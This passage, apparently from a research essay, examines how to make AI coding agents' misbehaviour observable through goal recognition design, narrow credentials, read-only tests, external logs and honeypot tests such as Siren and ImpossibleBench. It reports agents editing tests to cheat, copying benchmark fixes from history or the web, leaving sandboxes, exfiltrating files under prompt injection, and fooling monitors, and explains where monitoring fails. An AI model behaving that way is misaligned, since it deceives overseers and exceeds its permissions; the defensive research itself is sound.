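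Badly placed restrictions can make goals harder to recognize. In *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo (2024) deliberately did this on the same kind of grid to protect an agent's privacy. They removed four actions, which forced the agent to take four steps before it could reveal its goal. An operator who sends all of an agent's work through one general-purpose gateway might produce the same effect by accident.

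### Two plans for one database

Suppose a coding agent has command-line access and one administrator credential for a company's database. Its task is to fix a wrong setting, but the same access would also let it copy the customer data.

| Step | Fix the setting | Copy the customer data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the shell | Open the shell |
| 2 | Load the administrator credential | Load the administrator credential |
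| 3 | Connect to the database | Connect to the database |
| 4 | Update the setting | Read the customer table |
| 5 | | Write the records to a file |

The two plans share their first three steps, so wcd is 3. By the time the observer can tell the plans apart, the agent already has a connection with full rights and is reading the records.

Now suppose the operator replaces the administrator credential with one that can only change settings and another that can only read customer data. The plans are as long as before, so the change doesn't slow an honest agent, but they diverge after the first step and wcd falls to 1. An alarm can go off when the agent loads the wrong credential, before it has connected to anything. A separate tool for changing settings would reduce wcd to 0, because the agent would no longer need the shell for that job. Operators can make many similar choices when they lay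 out repositories and tools.

If the agent never needs customer data, ordinary access control is enough, and the operator should withhold that credential. Goal recognition design is useful when the agent needs both kinds of access on different days, for example because it also answers support requests. The 2014 condition that no goal may become harder to reach makes sense for such an agent, because each of its jobs is legitimate at some time. An operator would want to drop the condition for a goal that is always forbidden, and the 2019 framework allows this because it leaves the choice of constraints to the designer.

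The improvement depends on details that are easy to get wrong. If the settings credential can also read the customer table, the agent can use it to copy the data, and wcd is still 3. Wcd also stays at 3 if the log shows that the agent loaded a credential and connected but not which credential it was, because both plans then produce the same first three entries. The same is true if the observer has to allow for one wasted step, such as the agent loading both credentials because it isn't sure which it needs.

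That last case also shows one way wcd is too pessimistic. It measures how long an observer could confuse two goals if both were equally acceptable. But the operator knows which job the agent has today, and loading the customer-data credential during a settings job is a deviation whatever the agent means to do with it. A monitor can raise an alarm at that point without waiting to be certain of the agent's goal.

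### Plans and expectations

Knowing an agent's goal is sometimes not enough. An agent trying to make a failing test pass can repair the program or weaken the test, and its principals care a great deal which it does. Earlier planning researchers introduced worst-case plan distinctiveness (wcpd), which Pozanco and colleagues define as the length of the longest prefix that any two different plans share, even if both lead to the same goal. It is never lower than wcd. In the five-by-five grid, both start at 4. Removing one action brings wcd to 0, but bringing wcpd to 0 takes three removals, which leave only one shortest route to each goal. Losing the alternatives would be a serious drawback for a coding agent, which people value partly because it finds solutions they hadn't thought of.

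Two other measures concern what the observer believes. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) models an observer who weighs several hypotheses about an agent and updates their probabilities as it acts. The legibility of a sequence of actions τ is the probability the observer gives to the agent's true goal after seeing τ, P(true goal | τ). Its explicability is the total probability the observer then gives to all the hypotheses they can spell out. The remaining probability goes to M₀, the hypothesis that the agent is doing something the observer hasn't thought of. Under M₀, every possible behavior has the same small probability.

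Suppose an observer initially assigns a probability of 45% to the agent fixing a setting, 45% to it copying data, and 10% to M₀. The agent then does something odd, which has a probability of 0.1% under each of the two known goals and 5% under M₀. By Bayes' rule, the probability of M₀ rises to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0009), or about 85%. The observer doesn't know what the agent wants, but has good reason to investigate. M₀ partly solves one of the main problems with wcd, which is that it covers only listed goals.

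Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior*, used explicability as a target for redesign. They score a robot's plan by its distance from the nearest plan that a human observer would expect:

inexplicability(π) = min δ(π, π_H), over all expected plans π_H

where δ measures the difference between two plans. In their example, a robot waiter can't pass between two tables, but the customers don't know this and wonder why it takes the long way around. Two barriers between the tables make the obstacle visible. The robot's route is the same as before, and only the customers' expectations have changed. A software operator could do something similar by giving the monitor an accurate list of what the agent can and can't do.

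In simulations on three planning domains, redesign cut the average inexplicability score by about 85% in one, 59% in another, and 29% to 39% in the third. The robot's plans became 8% to 15% longer in two of the domains. The optimization also weighed the cost of the changes, and it added the restaurant barriers only when the robot would serve the same customers repeatedly. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that a caged robot would be perfectly explicable but unable to do its work. They did not test the method with human observers, and they assumed that the robot wants to meet people's expectations, which may not be true of a misaligned agent.

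### Experiments with people

For ten years, researchers tested goal recognition design only on simulated agents. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) believe they were the first to test redesigned environments on people. In their first experiment, 200 online workers each played 15 games in which they steered from a start to a goal on a six-by-six grid with blocked cells. A model that assumed they would take a shortest path predicted 71% of the moves in the test set, while a small neural network trained on 160 of the workers predicted 84%. Even in a tiny maze with a clear goal, people strayed from the shortest path often enough that a model trained on their behavior predicted their moves better.

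Kasumba and colleagues then generated 30 new grids and prepared four versions of each, the original and three redesigns made by different methods with up to 20 changes allowed. They assigned another 200 workers to one version each and gave them one of two goals in every grid. To measure how hard the goals were to recognize, they counted the moves that pairs of workers with different goals had in common. The redesign based on the learned model of human behavior generally produced the least overlap, and in at least a quarter of cases it left none. A program that guessed the goal from the first part of each worker's moves also did best on the grids redesigned with this model.

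This is good evidence that redesign can work on agents who don't plan perfectly, but it has limits. The experiment allowed twenty changes to a grid of 36 cells, and few operators of real systems would be able to change that much. The program that guessed the goals used the same model of behavior as the winning redesign, which may have given that redesign an advantage, although the count of shared moves doesn't have this problem. The workers also had no reason to hide where they were going.

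Sreedharan and colleagues showed each participant the path of an office robot and asked what it was trying to do. The robot might be fetching coffee, collecting mail or doing something else, and the pictures also contained a plant and a trash bin that the instructions never mentioned. One path was a strange detour that made it impossible to reach the mail. 27 of 30 participants answered that the robot was fetching neither coffee nor mail, although the path is strong evidence for coffee under the older definition of legibility, which considers only the listed goals. With a more natural path to the coffee, 28 of 31 recognized the goal.

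The result matters for wcd, which also works by elimination. In a cluttered environment, an observer who has ruled out all but one of the listed goals may still reasonably doubt that the agent is pursuing the remaining one. An agent's environment is usually far more cluttered than a picture with a plant and a trash bin.

### How well the assumptions fit AI agents

The original theory assumes that the observer has a complete list of goals, that the agent takes an optimal path, and that the observer sees every action. Researchers have since relaxed all three to some degree.

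An operator can list the jobs an agent may have to do, but not everything it might want to do instead. If the agent's true goal is missing from the list, its early steps may still fit a permitted job, and the observer will draw the wrong conclusion. If the steps fit nothing on the list, that is at least a warning, which M₀ formalizes. However, honest but unusual work will also look suspicious.

The assumption of optimal behavior is further from the truth. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren et al., 2015) extended the theory to agents that depart from the best path, either naively or on purpose. If airport passengers can waste two steps, wcd rises from 4 to 6, the single barrier no longer helps, and it takes three barriers to bring wcd back to 0. In the intrusion-detection domain, the average wcd rose from 1.1 with no wasted steps to 2.7, 3.8 and 4.9 with one, two and three.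 An AI agent can waste hundreds of steps, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it tried to get a PyPI account, and nobody could have set a useful limit on its detours in advance.

The approach of Kasumba and colleagues looks more promising here because it doesn't need such a limit. A developer could train a model of agent behavior on the transcripts it already has. But the method assumes that behavior stays the same, and developers replace their models every few months. The transcripts also come mostly from honest sessions, so they are weak evidence of how a misaligned agent would act.

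Missing observations are easier to deal with, since the 2019 framework covers hidden actions and noisy sensors. In the airport with one barrier, an optimal passenger can take one unseen step if there is no sensor beside the entrance, and adding that sensor brings wcd back to 0. *New metrics and algorithms for stochastic goal recognition design problems* (Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh, 2017) addresses a version in which actions have uncertain outcomes, as many commands do. However, Keren and colleagues noted in 2019 that every existing model still assumed an agent with full knowledge of its environment. A coding agent usually starts by searching a repository it has never seen, and much of that search would look the same whatever its goal.

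The theory also mostly assumes an agent that ignores its observer. Because wcd is a worst case, it covers an agent that picks the most ambiguous plan within the permitted cost, but not one that exceeds that cost to mislead the observer. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that an agent can use the same measures of legibility to suggest a false goal. Keren and colleagues mention a game-theoretic version of the problem for attackers who disguise their targets.

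Relaxing these assumptions does little to help with an agent whose permitted work also serves a second aim. The 2014 paper proves that the optimal plans for two goals can share a prefix as long as the entire shorter plan. Suppose an operator asks an agent to move a customer database to a new server. The agent has to read every record and write it somewhere else. If it also wants a copy for itself, its plan may be the assigned plan with one more action at the end. In that case, wcd equals the full length of the assigned job, and the observer can't tell which goal the agent has until the job is done.

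The problem is worse if the assigned work itself achieves the second aim. An agent that wants wider permissions next month may do excellent work today, exactly as an honest agent would, so there is no extra action for a sensor to record. The designer's only option is to change the permitted plan, for example by providing a migration tool that moves the records without showing them to the agent. This can work for a specific danger such as data theft, but not for an aim like earning trust, which any useful work would serve.

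Computation time is another obstacle. On a 13-by-13 grid, neither an exhaustive search nor the faster 2014 method finished a redesign within an hour. Pozanco and colleagues' program was about a hundred times faster than the older one on the problems both could improve, but within its 15-minute limit it improved only about 16% of problems on the measures of transparency and privacy. A real repository with a shell has far more possible actions than any of these benchmarks. For now, an operator could calculate wcd for a simplified sketch of a system, like the database example, but not for the system itself.

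No published study appears to apply goal recognition design to language-model agents, but three recent papers come close. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model as the observer, not as the observed agent. In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025), the observer can act in the environment to find out the agent's goal sooner. *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) studies how to choose incentives that make different types of agent behave differently, so that an observer with partial information can tell them apart. The experiment that Kasumba and colleagues ran on people would be fairly easy to repeat with AI agents. Researchers could give copies of a model different goals in the same repository, count the actions the copies share before they diverge, and see whether separate credentials or better logs reduce that number.

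## The case for legible environments: repositories, tools and logs

Nobody can yet calculate wcd for a working code repository, but engineers can still use the idea behind it. They can arrange the repository so that an honest job takes a small, predictable set of actions and most other aims require actions outside that set. A monitor then only has to compare what the agent did with what the job needed. Most of the measures, such as narrow permissions, protected tests and reliable logs, are already common among careful software teams. Much of their appeal is that they also catch honest mistakes, including those that people make.

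### The footprint of a one-line fix

Suppose a customer complains that an invoice is a cent short. The invoicing program rounds the tax on each line before adding the lines up, so three lines with 33.3 cents of tax each come to 99 cents. The company's rule is to add first and round at the end, which gives $1.00. The fix is a one-line change to totals.py, and an operator who knows the program could write down in advance what the job should involve.

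| | Expected in this job |
|---|---|
| Files read | The bug report, the repository's instructions for agents, totals.py, the code that calls it, its tests |
| Files changed | One line of totals.py, perhaps one new test |
| Tools | Search, read, edit, run the tests, submit the change |
| Network calls | The company's code host and the model's provider |

Suppose the agent deviates in one of three ways. It might loosen a test so that a missing cent no longer counts as a failure. It might connect to the live database and read real customers' invoices to find more examples of the bug. Or it might upload one of those invoices to a public website that checks tax calculations. An overeager agent could do any of these without meaning harm.

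In an ordinary repository, all three actions are easy to miss. The tests sit beside the code and honest fixes often change both, so a reviewer who sees an edited test and a passing run has little reason to investigate. The database password is in a settings file that the invoicing program also uses, so in the database log the agent's access looks like that program's. If the agent writes a short script to upload the invoice, the command log records only the command that ran the script. That log is often a plain file in the home directory, where the agent can edit it.

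### Tools named for their purpose

An agent's log is less informative when the agent works through a shell, the program that runs typed commands, because it can do almost anything with that one tool. If the operator instead provides separate tools with names like "run tests", "edit source" and "look up customer", the log shows what each action was for. Even someone who can't read code can then notice that an agent looked up a customer while fixing a rounding error.

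Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives some reasons to make agents' environments legible. The company expects developers who use Claude Code, its coding agent, to understand shell commands, but doesn't expect this of the office workers who use Claude Cowork, its agent for general desk work. It warns that even developers will find it harder to notice an agent going off course as models write more ambitious commands. It also points out that an organization can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can write to the live system.

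Narrow tools make agents less flexible. Anthropic says that coding agents have limited usefulness without access to files, a shell and a network. Someone also has to build the tools, and Anthropic's experience with custom software is discouraging. The established isolation software held up in all its products, but the parts its own engineers had added around it failed. A set of purpose-named tools would also be new custom software. If an outside company hosts a tool, the tool's behavior can change after the operator has approved it, even though its name stays the same.

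A "run tests" tool executes code that the agent has just written, so an agent that can edit a program and run its tests can do whatever the sandbox allows, and the log will still show a test run. Clear tool names make honest work easier to follow, but the sandbox has to limit what the agent can do.

### Plans to compare with the result

An operator can also ask the agent for a plan before it changes anything, listing the files it will edit and the services it will contact. A program then compares the plan with the finished change. For the invoice fix, the plan would name totals.py and one new test, so an edit to the build settings wouldn't match. This exposes work that has grown beyond its scope, whatever the reason. A misaligned agent can state a false plan, but its work won't match unless it follows that plan.

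A program should compare the two lists of files mechanically. This looks safer than using a monitor that considers the agent's explanation, because Anthropic's offline monitor missed nearly all of the misconduct when it read Mythos 5's reasoning.

The main drawback is that an agent often learns what it needs to change only by looking around, so it will have to amend its plan. If a person must approve each amendment, the work slows down, but if amendments go through automatically, the check catches very little. An agent can also write a plan so vague that any action fits it.

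A plan doesn't help if the request itself is malicious. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A plan based on that prompt would have included the theft. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic could have stopped the theft.

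### A credential for each task

In the database example, separate credentials for settings and customer data made the two plans diverge sooner. An operator can go further and issue a new credential for each task, limit it to what the task needs and cancel it afterwards. The operator can then tell the agent from the invoicing program in the database log, and any use of the credential after the job has ended is suspicious. Claude Cowork works roughly this way. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, while the user's credentials stay outside. The virtual machine gets only a limited session token, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own access.

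An incident that an outside party reported to Anthropic shows what such a token can reveal. A malicious file in a user's workspace contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them to the attacker's account through Anthropic's programming interface. Cowork needs that interface, so its network filter allowed the address and let the upload through. Anthropic then added a proxy (a program that relays network traffic) that passes a request to the interface only if it carries the session's own token. The proxy had to sit inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers.

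Per-task credentials take work to administer, and a long job may outlast its credential. They also can't be narrower than the task, so a credential for "keep the invoicing program running" would cover almost everything the program can do.

### Tests and settings the agent can't edit

An agent that can edit its own tests can decide whether it passes. SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark that gives an agent a real repository from before someone fixed a bug and asks it to fix that bug. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark, explains in *SWE-bench Verified* that it tells the model in the prompt not to modify the tests. But an instruction alone doesn't prevent the agent from editing the test files, and a forbidden edit looks like any other edit.

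If the operator makes the test folder read-only, an agent's attempt to edit the tests fails and leaves an entry in the log. The final check should also use a copy of the tests that the agent can't reach, so that a weakened test can't affect the result. Operators can do this with ordinary file permissions. Claude Cowork, for example, can open a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete.

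Build settings need the same protection, because they determine which programs run and when. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run in Claude Code before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code ran a command from a downloaded repository's settings file as it started. An attacker could exploit this, and an agent that can edit such a file has similar power over what runs next.

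Honest agents will sometimes run into these barriers. For example, the invoicing program may have an old test that expects 99 cents, so the correct repair makes the test fail. The agent would then have to ask a person to change the test and wait for an answer before completing a one-line fix.

### Answers left in the repository

A repository can also contain things the agent should not read. In 2025 it emerged that coding agents working on SWE-bench had found the answers in the repositories' Git history, which still held the later changes that fixed the bugs. The benchmark's maintainers had believed their code for removing those changes was sufficient, but it wasn't, and they patched it. The problem seemed to affect only more recent models, so a layout that had worked well enough stopped working as the agents improved.

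The patch closed only one route. In a 2026 audit, Cursor, which makes a coding editor, found that in 57% of runs Claude Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the accepted fix or the corrected file on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9% of runs, the model took the fix from the repository's later history. Installed software can also contain clues that a fix exists. One task concerned a 2019 bug in jq, a small data-processing program, but the test machine had a version of jq from after the repair.

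Superconductor, which also benchmarks coding agents, found 49 contaminated solutions in its own tests. In 12 of them, the agent had searched GitHub as well as the local history. Ten of those 12 came from agents running Grok 4.5. The company now runs a cleanup step before an agent starts.

These searches were hard to recognize as cheating because developers read a repository's history all the time, often to find out why a line exists. Cursor's stricter setup gives the agent a repository with only one commit, or saved version, and blocks the network by default. An agent that looks online for the published fix then triggers a refused connection, which is much easier to interpret than a search through the history.

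The restrictions can change the results a great deal. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a blog post about a related benchmark, reports that the model GLM-5.2 scored 21.48 percentage points lower with controls against cheating than in the usual setup. Some of that drop may come from blocking honest work, since an agent can use the web to read documentation as well as to copy answers. A benchmark can remove commits from after the bug report without losing anything, but a company's repository history contains useful information, so the company would probably do better to keep it and withhold only colleagues' unfinished branches.

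### Small changes and the people who read them

A person still has to read the finished change. A reviewer can compare a small change with the request in seconds and will notice if a one-line fix also touches the payroll code. The same addition is much harder to spot inside a 600-line cleanup.

Human reviewers catch problems that tests miss. METR (2026) asked project maintainers to review patches from five models released in 2024 and 2025, along with the original human fixes. The models' patches had passed SWE-bench's automated grader, but the maintainers would not have merged many of them. METR's staff had already removed leftover debugging files, so the agents' original changes were more cluttered than the ones the maintainers saw. Because the patches came from ordinary benchmark runs, the study is evidence about poor work and provides little evidence of how often a reviewer would catch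 deliberate misconduct.

Splitting work into small changes also means more reviews, and people get tired of them. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission prompts, and Anthropic found that the more prompts they saw, the less attention they paid to each. When the company added a sandbox where the agent could work without asking, prompts fell by 84%. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often, apparently because they were watching the general direction of the work.

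People can approve a command faster than they can review code, so these figures are only indirect evidence about small changes. They still suggest that an operator should divide the work by purpose, with one change per request, rather than split a single repair into ten pieces that each need approval.

### Marks that reveal an unread change

Open-source projects face a harder version of this problem, because strangers send them AI-written changes that the sender may never have read. In 2026 two Linux projects tried to expose such submissions through AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents. More than 60,000 open-source projects use the format, according to its website.

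*Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys* (Churchill, 2026) describes two schemes. NetworkManager, which handles network connections on many Linux computers, added an instruction telling bots to include the word "biblioklept", meaning a book thief, in the messages they write to the project. The word would not normally appear in a discussion of networking, so an automated check can search for it. In systemd, which starts and manages the other services on most Linux systems, an agent that edits the source code must add the line "Remove this line to confirm you've reviewed this PR before submitting" to the top of the README file. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.) A person is supposed to delete the line, so if it is still there, probably nobody reviewed the change.

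The line became part of systemd 262, which came out on September 22, 2026. Whittaker (2026), in *systemd 262 Released with Static PID 1, Intel TDX, TPM Improvements*, calls it a "rather unusual development safeguard", and *systemd 262* (2026), a Russian release notice, says its purpose is to attribute AI changes correctly. The project already had a rule on disclosing AI use, in the *AGENTS.md* for version 260.1, and contribution guidelines that require contributors to understand their code or risk exclusion. Those rules depend on contributors being honest, while the README line also works on dishonest contributors if they are careless.

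NetworkManager's word shows that an AI wrote the message, even if a person then read it and left the word in, while the systemd line shows that nobody checked the change. If most patches come to involve AI, the systemd line will probably stay informative for longer.

Churchill argues that an agent has no good option, because ignoring the file breaks the project's rules. But an agent that never reads the file leaves no mark and passes the automated check. The marks come from obedient agents with inattentive owners, so they are weak evidence that an agent is itself misaligned. Churchill is more convincing about the method's danger, which is that a hostile repository can use the same obedience to steer an agent. Operators should therefore enforce permissions in code that no instruction file can change.

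Developers of Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, had discussed a similar use of the file a year earlier, in *doc: add AGENTS.md* (October 2025). One objection was that people might disclose their use of AI by accident, since nobody would search a mass of generated commits for a tag. A project member replied that the file should cover cases like this, and that contributors who don't read their own submissions are at fault.

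The Linux kernel used to require contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag to the permanent record of patches they made with a language model, but many left it out, often because they didn't know the rule. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reported the end of the requirement in October. The maintainers still want to know how a patch came about, according to a report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), but contributors can now explain this in the patch's cover letter. LPAR, a blog hostile to the change, objects that when a serious defect turns up later, nobody will readily know whether an AI introduced it. That is a fair point about investigations, but the cover letter may work just as well for noticing a problem during review, as long as people fill it in.

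### Logs the agent can't rewrite

These measures produce evidence only if the record is reliable. An append-only log helps because nobody can change or delete old entries. The entries should come from the network proxy, the database and other software around the agent, because the agent's own summary includes only what the agent chose to report. Separate records from several systems also let an observer compare them. If the database recorded a connection that matches no command in the log, the agent may have connected from inside a script.

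Log entries should also leave the agent's machine immediately, because an agent that gains full control of the machine could alter anything stored there. Similarly, Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms in Claude Cowork's virtual machine and says that the two enforced from outside its operating system would survive such a takeover.

A complete log also collects passwords and customer records, so it needs protection of its own, and somebody has to read it. While agents were taking answers from the repositories' later history, SWE-bench's transcripts were public, but readers had to download them from cloud storage. The maintainers responded by working on a searchable web viewer.

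An accurate log of outgoing actions can still look innocent. Anthropic warns that if malicious text in a tool's output leads an agent to send data away, the log shows only a successful, authorized call, with no sign of trouble. This is a good reason to inspect a tool's output before the model reads it, as Anthropic does. The warning seems a little too strong, though, because a log that also kept the tool's output would preserve the malicious text for an investigator.

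### Isolation that shuts out the monitor

Some ways of containing an agent make it harder to observe. Large companies usually install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors running programs and files on their computers for signs of an attack. When their security teams evaluated Claude Cowork, they asked why this software couldn't monitor what the agent was doing. The virtual machine that contained Claude also blocked the security software, so Cowork looked like one opaque process from the outside.

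Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs from Cowork after the fact, and acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. The difference mattered in the four break-ins, where months of logs went unread.

The company has also moved parts of Cowork out of the virtual machine. Local tool servers used to run inside it, where they were harder to audit, and now run on the user's computer like other software. The program that directs the agent also moved out, mainly because a failure in the virtual machine had made the whole product unusable. The code that Claude writes still runs inside the virtual machine.

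A lighter sandbox, such as the one in Claude Code, restricts an ordinary process on the user's computer, so security software there can presumably still observe it. But its barrier is weaker. In Claude Code, a privileged program outside the sandbox decides whether each command needs to run inside it, and malicious text or a tired user's approval can cause that program to make an exception. An operator who needs the stronger barrier could put sensors inside the virtual machine and send their readings out in real time. Anthropic advises builders of similar systems to raise the matter with security teams early.

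### The same fix after restructuring

Suppose the operator of the invoicing program has made all these changes. The agent states a plan, works in a sandbox with no open internet access and no customer credential, and can't edit the existing tests. Other systems write the log.

| Deviation | Trace in the ordinary repository | Trace in the restructured one |
|---|---|---|
| Loosens a test | An edited test beside the fix | A refused write to the test folder |
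| Reads customers' invoices | A database visit under the program's usual password | A request for a credential that the plan doesn't mention |
| Uploads an invoice | A command that runs a script | A refused connection to an outside address |

In the ordinary repository, the first person likely to notice anything is the reviewer, who sees the change after the agent has read the invoices and uploaded one. In the restructured repository, each deviation fails at the first attempt and leaves a distinctive log entry. Not every such entry would mean misconduct. For example, many programs automatically check for updates online, and the log would record those refused connections too.

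An agent can also do the job badly while staying within its expected footprint. A line that always rounds the total up would correct this customer's invoice but overcharge other customers by a fraction of a cent. The agent would have read the same files, used the same tools and changed the same line as in an honest repair. To catch the error, a reviewer would have to understand the line, or the company would need a test with an invoice whose tax should round down.

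## The case for honeypot tests

Decoys and well-arranged repositories show an operator the misbehavior of an agent that is already deployed. If the agent misbehaves once in 100,000 sessions, the operator needs about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once, and by then the misbehavior has happened on a real system. Supporters of honeypot tests prefer to provoke misbehavior before release, in an environment built to contain it.

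### Why not wait for real cases

Real cases are rare and arrive late. Anthropic's search of hundreds of millions of transcripts found only the four break-ins, and according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four came from exercises by the same outside firm. A developer that learned only from such cases would have a few similar examples, and would probably have released new models by the time it found them. With a staged test, researchers can run the same scene many times, change one sentence of the instructions to see whether the behavior changes, and compare an old model with a new one.

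A honeypot test has to contain any misconduct it provokes. UK AISI's cyber exercise, which had open internet access, was very good at provoking misconduct but did not contain it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs.

A honeypot test also differs from a test of ability. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduces SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether an agent can break out of its sandbox, whereas a honeypot test measures whether it will leave when nobody has asked it to. As agents get better at escaping, developers can rely less on agents being unable to escape and need to know more about whether they are inclined to.

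### How Siren works

Siren, the test of weakened sandboxes that O'Rahilly and Kaviani published in November 2026, has 26 sandboxes, each with a deliberate flaw. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, lists the kinds of isolation they use, all ordinary ways to confine an agent: Linux namespaces, which limit what a program can see of the machine it runs on; Docker and gVisor containers, which package a program apart from the rest of the system; and virtual machines.

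Each scenario gives the agent a routine software development or operations task. The designers place something just outside the sandbox that would make the task easier, such as a file, a credential or an imitation of an internet service. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, they then add what they call tempters. A tempter might be a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. The designers never tell the agent to leave the sandbox or authorize it to use what lies outside.

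The combinations produce more than 1,700 scenarios, which are the same for every model. All of them run inside a second, hardened sandbox with no connection to the outside world, so an agent that gets through the deliberate gap is still confined.

Suppose that in a scenario of this kind, the coding assistant is asked to find out why last night's invoices didn't go out. The mail server requires a password that the assistant doesn't have, but it can see an administrator's files through a badly configured shared folder. Those files include mail settings and a password. An honest assistant can report that it lacks the password and stop there. Siren uses three measures to track what else the assistant might do.

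| Measure | What counts | In the invoice scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching outside | The agent accesses, or tries to access, something beyond the boundary | It opens the administrator's folder |
| Use | The agent uses what it finds there | It copies a mail setting into its own work |
| Misaligned use | The agent uses it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows | It logs in with the administrator's password |

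The measures give very different pictures of the same model, so it is important to know which one a percentage refers to.

### Results by model

Anthropic ran six Claude models through 1,700 scenarios each, without the safeguards in its released products. The four newest, Mythos 5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5, reached for outside material in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They used it in a misaligned way in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, or roughly 10 to 27 cases per model. Mythos 5.1 did so in 12.7% of scenarios and Mythos 5 in 25.8% (about 440 cases).

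Press coverage sometimes conflated the measures. Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026) quotes a Wired report that the newest models "fell for the honeypot" between 0.6% and 1.6% of the time. As 杨 points out, that range covers only misaligned use. For an operator who worries about any crossing of the boundary, the relevant range is 21% to 32%.

Faisal also describes a separate escape evaluation with more than 1,800 scenarios. Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of them, compared with 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5 and a little over 3% for both Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. The drop is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one set of scenarios, although Anthropic was testing its own models in both evaluations.

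Anthropic isn't sure why the newer models do better. Oscar O'Rahilly, one of Siren's designers, told Wired that the company had added training against breaking rules in agentic work, both in its example data and in a few reinforcement learning environments, and that this could be a driving factor. He also said that the models reason about whether to give in to temptation, which may partly explain why smarter ones resist it more often. If the training scenes closely resembled Siren's, the score is less trustworthy, because it could improve more than the models' behavior in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic now runs Siren on every new Claude model before release, so the temptation to train towards it will grow, and the designers will probably have to keep writing scenarios that no model has trained on.

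A developer can also test other safeguards on Siren's recordings, as Anthropic did with honeytokens, without waiting for agents to escape from real sandboxes.

### Tests that contradict the task

Siren's measure of misaligned use depends on a judgment about what a task reasonably allows. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids most of that judgment by taking coding tasks from existing benchmarks and changing the tests so that they contradict the written description. For example, the description might call for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while one of the tests requires it to report that 7 is not prime. A correct program fails that test, so an agent that passes has departed from the description or tampered with the test. The invoicing program's old test, which expects 99 cents, would create the same conflict by accident.

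The researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, write two versions of the changes. The one-off version alters a single expected result. The conflicting version keeps the original check and adds another that expects a different result, so passing both requires cheating. The benchmark has 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real repositories, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming puzzles. Each task comes in both versions.

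A repository task was kept only if the original human fix and an empty change both failed the altered tests. This check removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions to check against, so a few of its altered puzzles may still be solvable.

The agents could read and edit the tests, but were instructed not to modify them and to stop and explain if they found one that was wrong. Even so, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repository tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. On the conflicting repository tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 49%. More capable models generally cheated more, although Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's also wrote programs that treated the tested cases differently from all others. The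 rates are out of date because these models are from 2025, but the method isn't specific to them.

Because any pass counts as a violation, Zhong and colleagues could change one condition at a time and see how each change affected the cheating rate.

| Condition changed | Effect on the cheating rate |
|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones, conflicting puzzles | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% |
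| Strict instructions instead of loose ones, conflicting repository tasks | GPT-5 fell from 66% to 54% |
| Tests hidden from the agent | Near zero, but the agent also did worse on the original, honest tasks |
| Tests made read-only | Edits no longer helped, other kinds of cheating remained |
| Several attempts allowed instead of one, conflicting repository tasks | The average over all models rose from 33% to 38% |
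| An option to stop and ask for a person, conflicting repository tasks | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12%, Opus 4.1 much less |

Giving GPT-5 the option to stop and hand the problem to a person reduced its cheating. That option should have made little difference if the model had wanted to deceive its users, so it seems more likely that the model kept trying because it saw no acceptable way to finish. The loosest instructions also told the agent both to follow the description and to pass every test, which is impossible, so a high cheating rate under those instructions reflects the instructions as much as the agent.

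A pass also doesn't always mean that the agent cheated on purpose. It shows only that the program departs from the description, which the test contradicts. When the researchers hid the tests, a few agents still passed, and most of those seemed to have written unusually accommodating programs in case there were unexpected tests.

The benchmark also supplies transcripts with known misconduct, which a developer can use to grade a monitor. Claude models acting as monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the repository tasks. In one case they missed, Opus 4.1 had called behavior that contradicted the task "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted the explanation.

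### What a clean result supports

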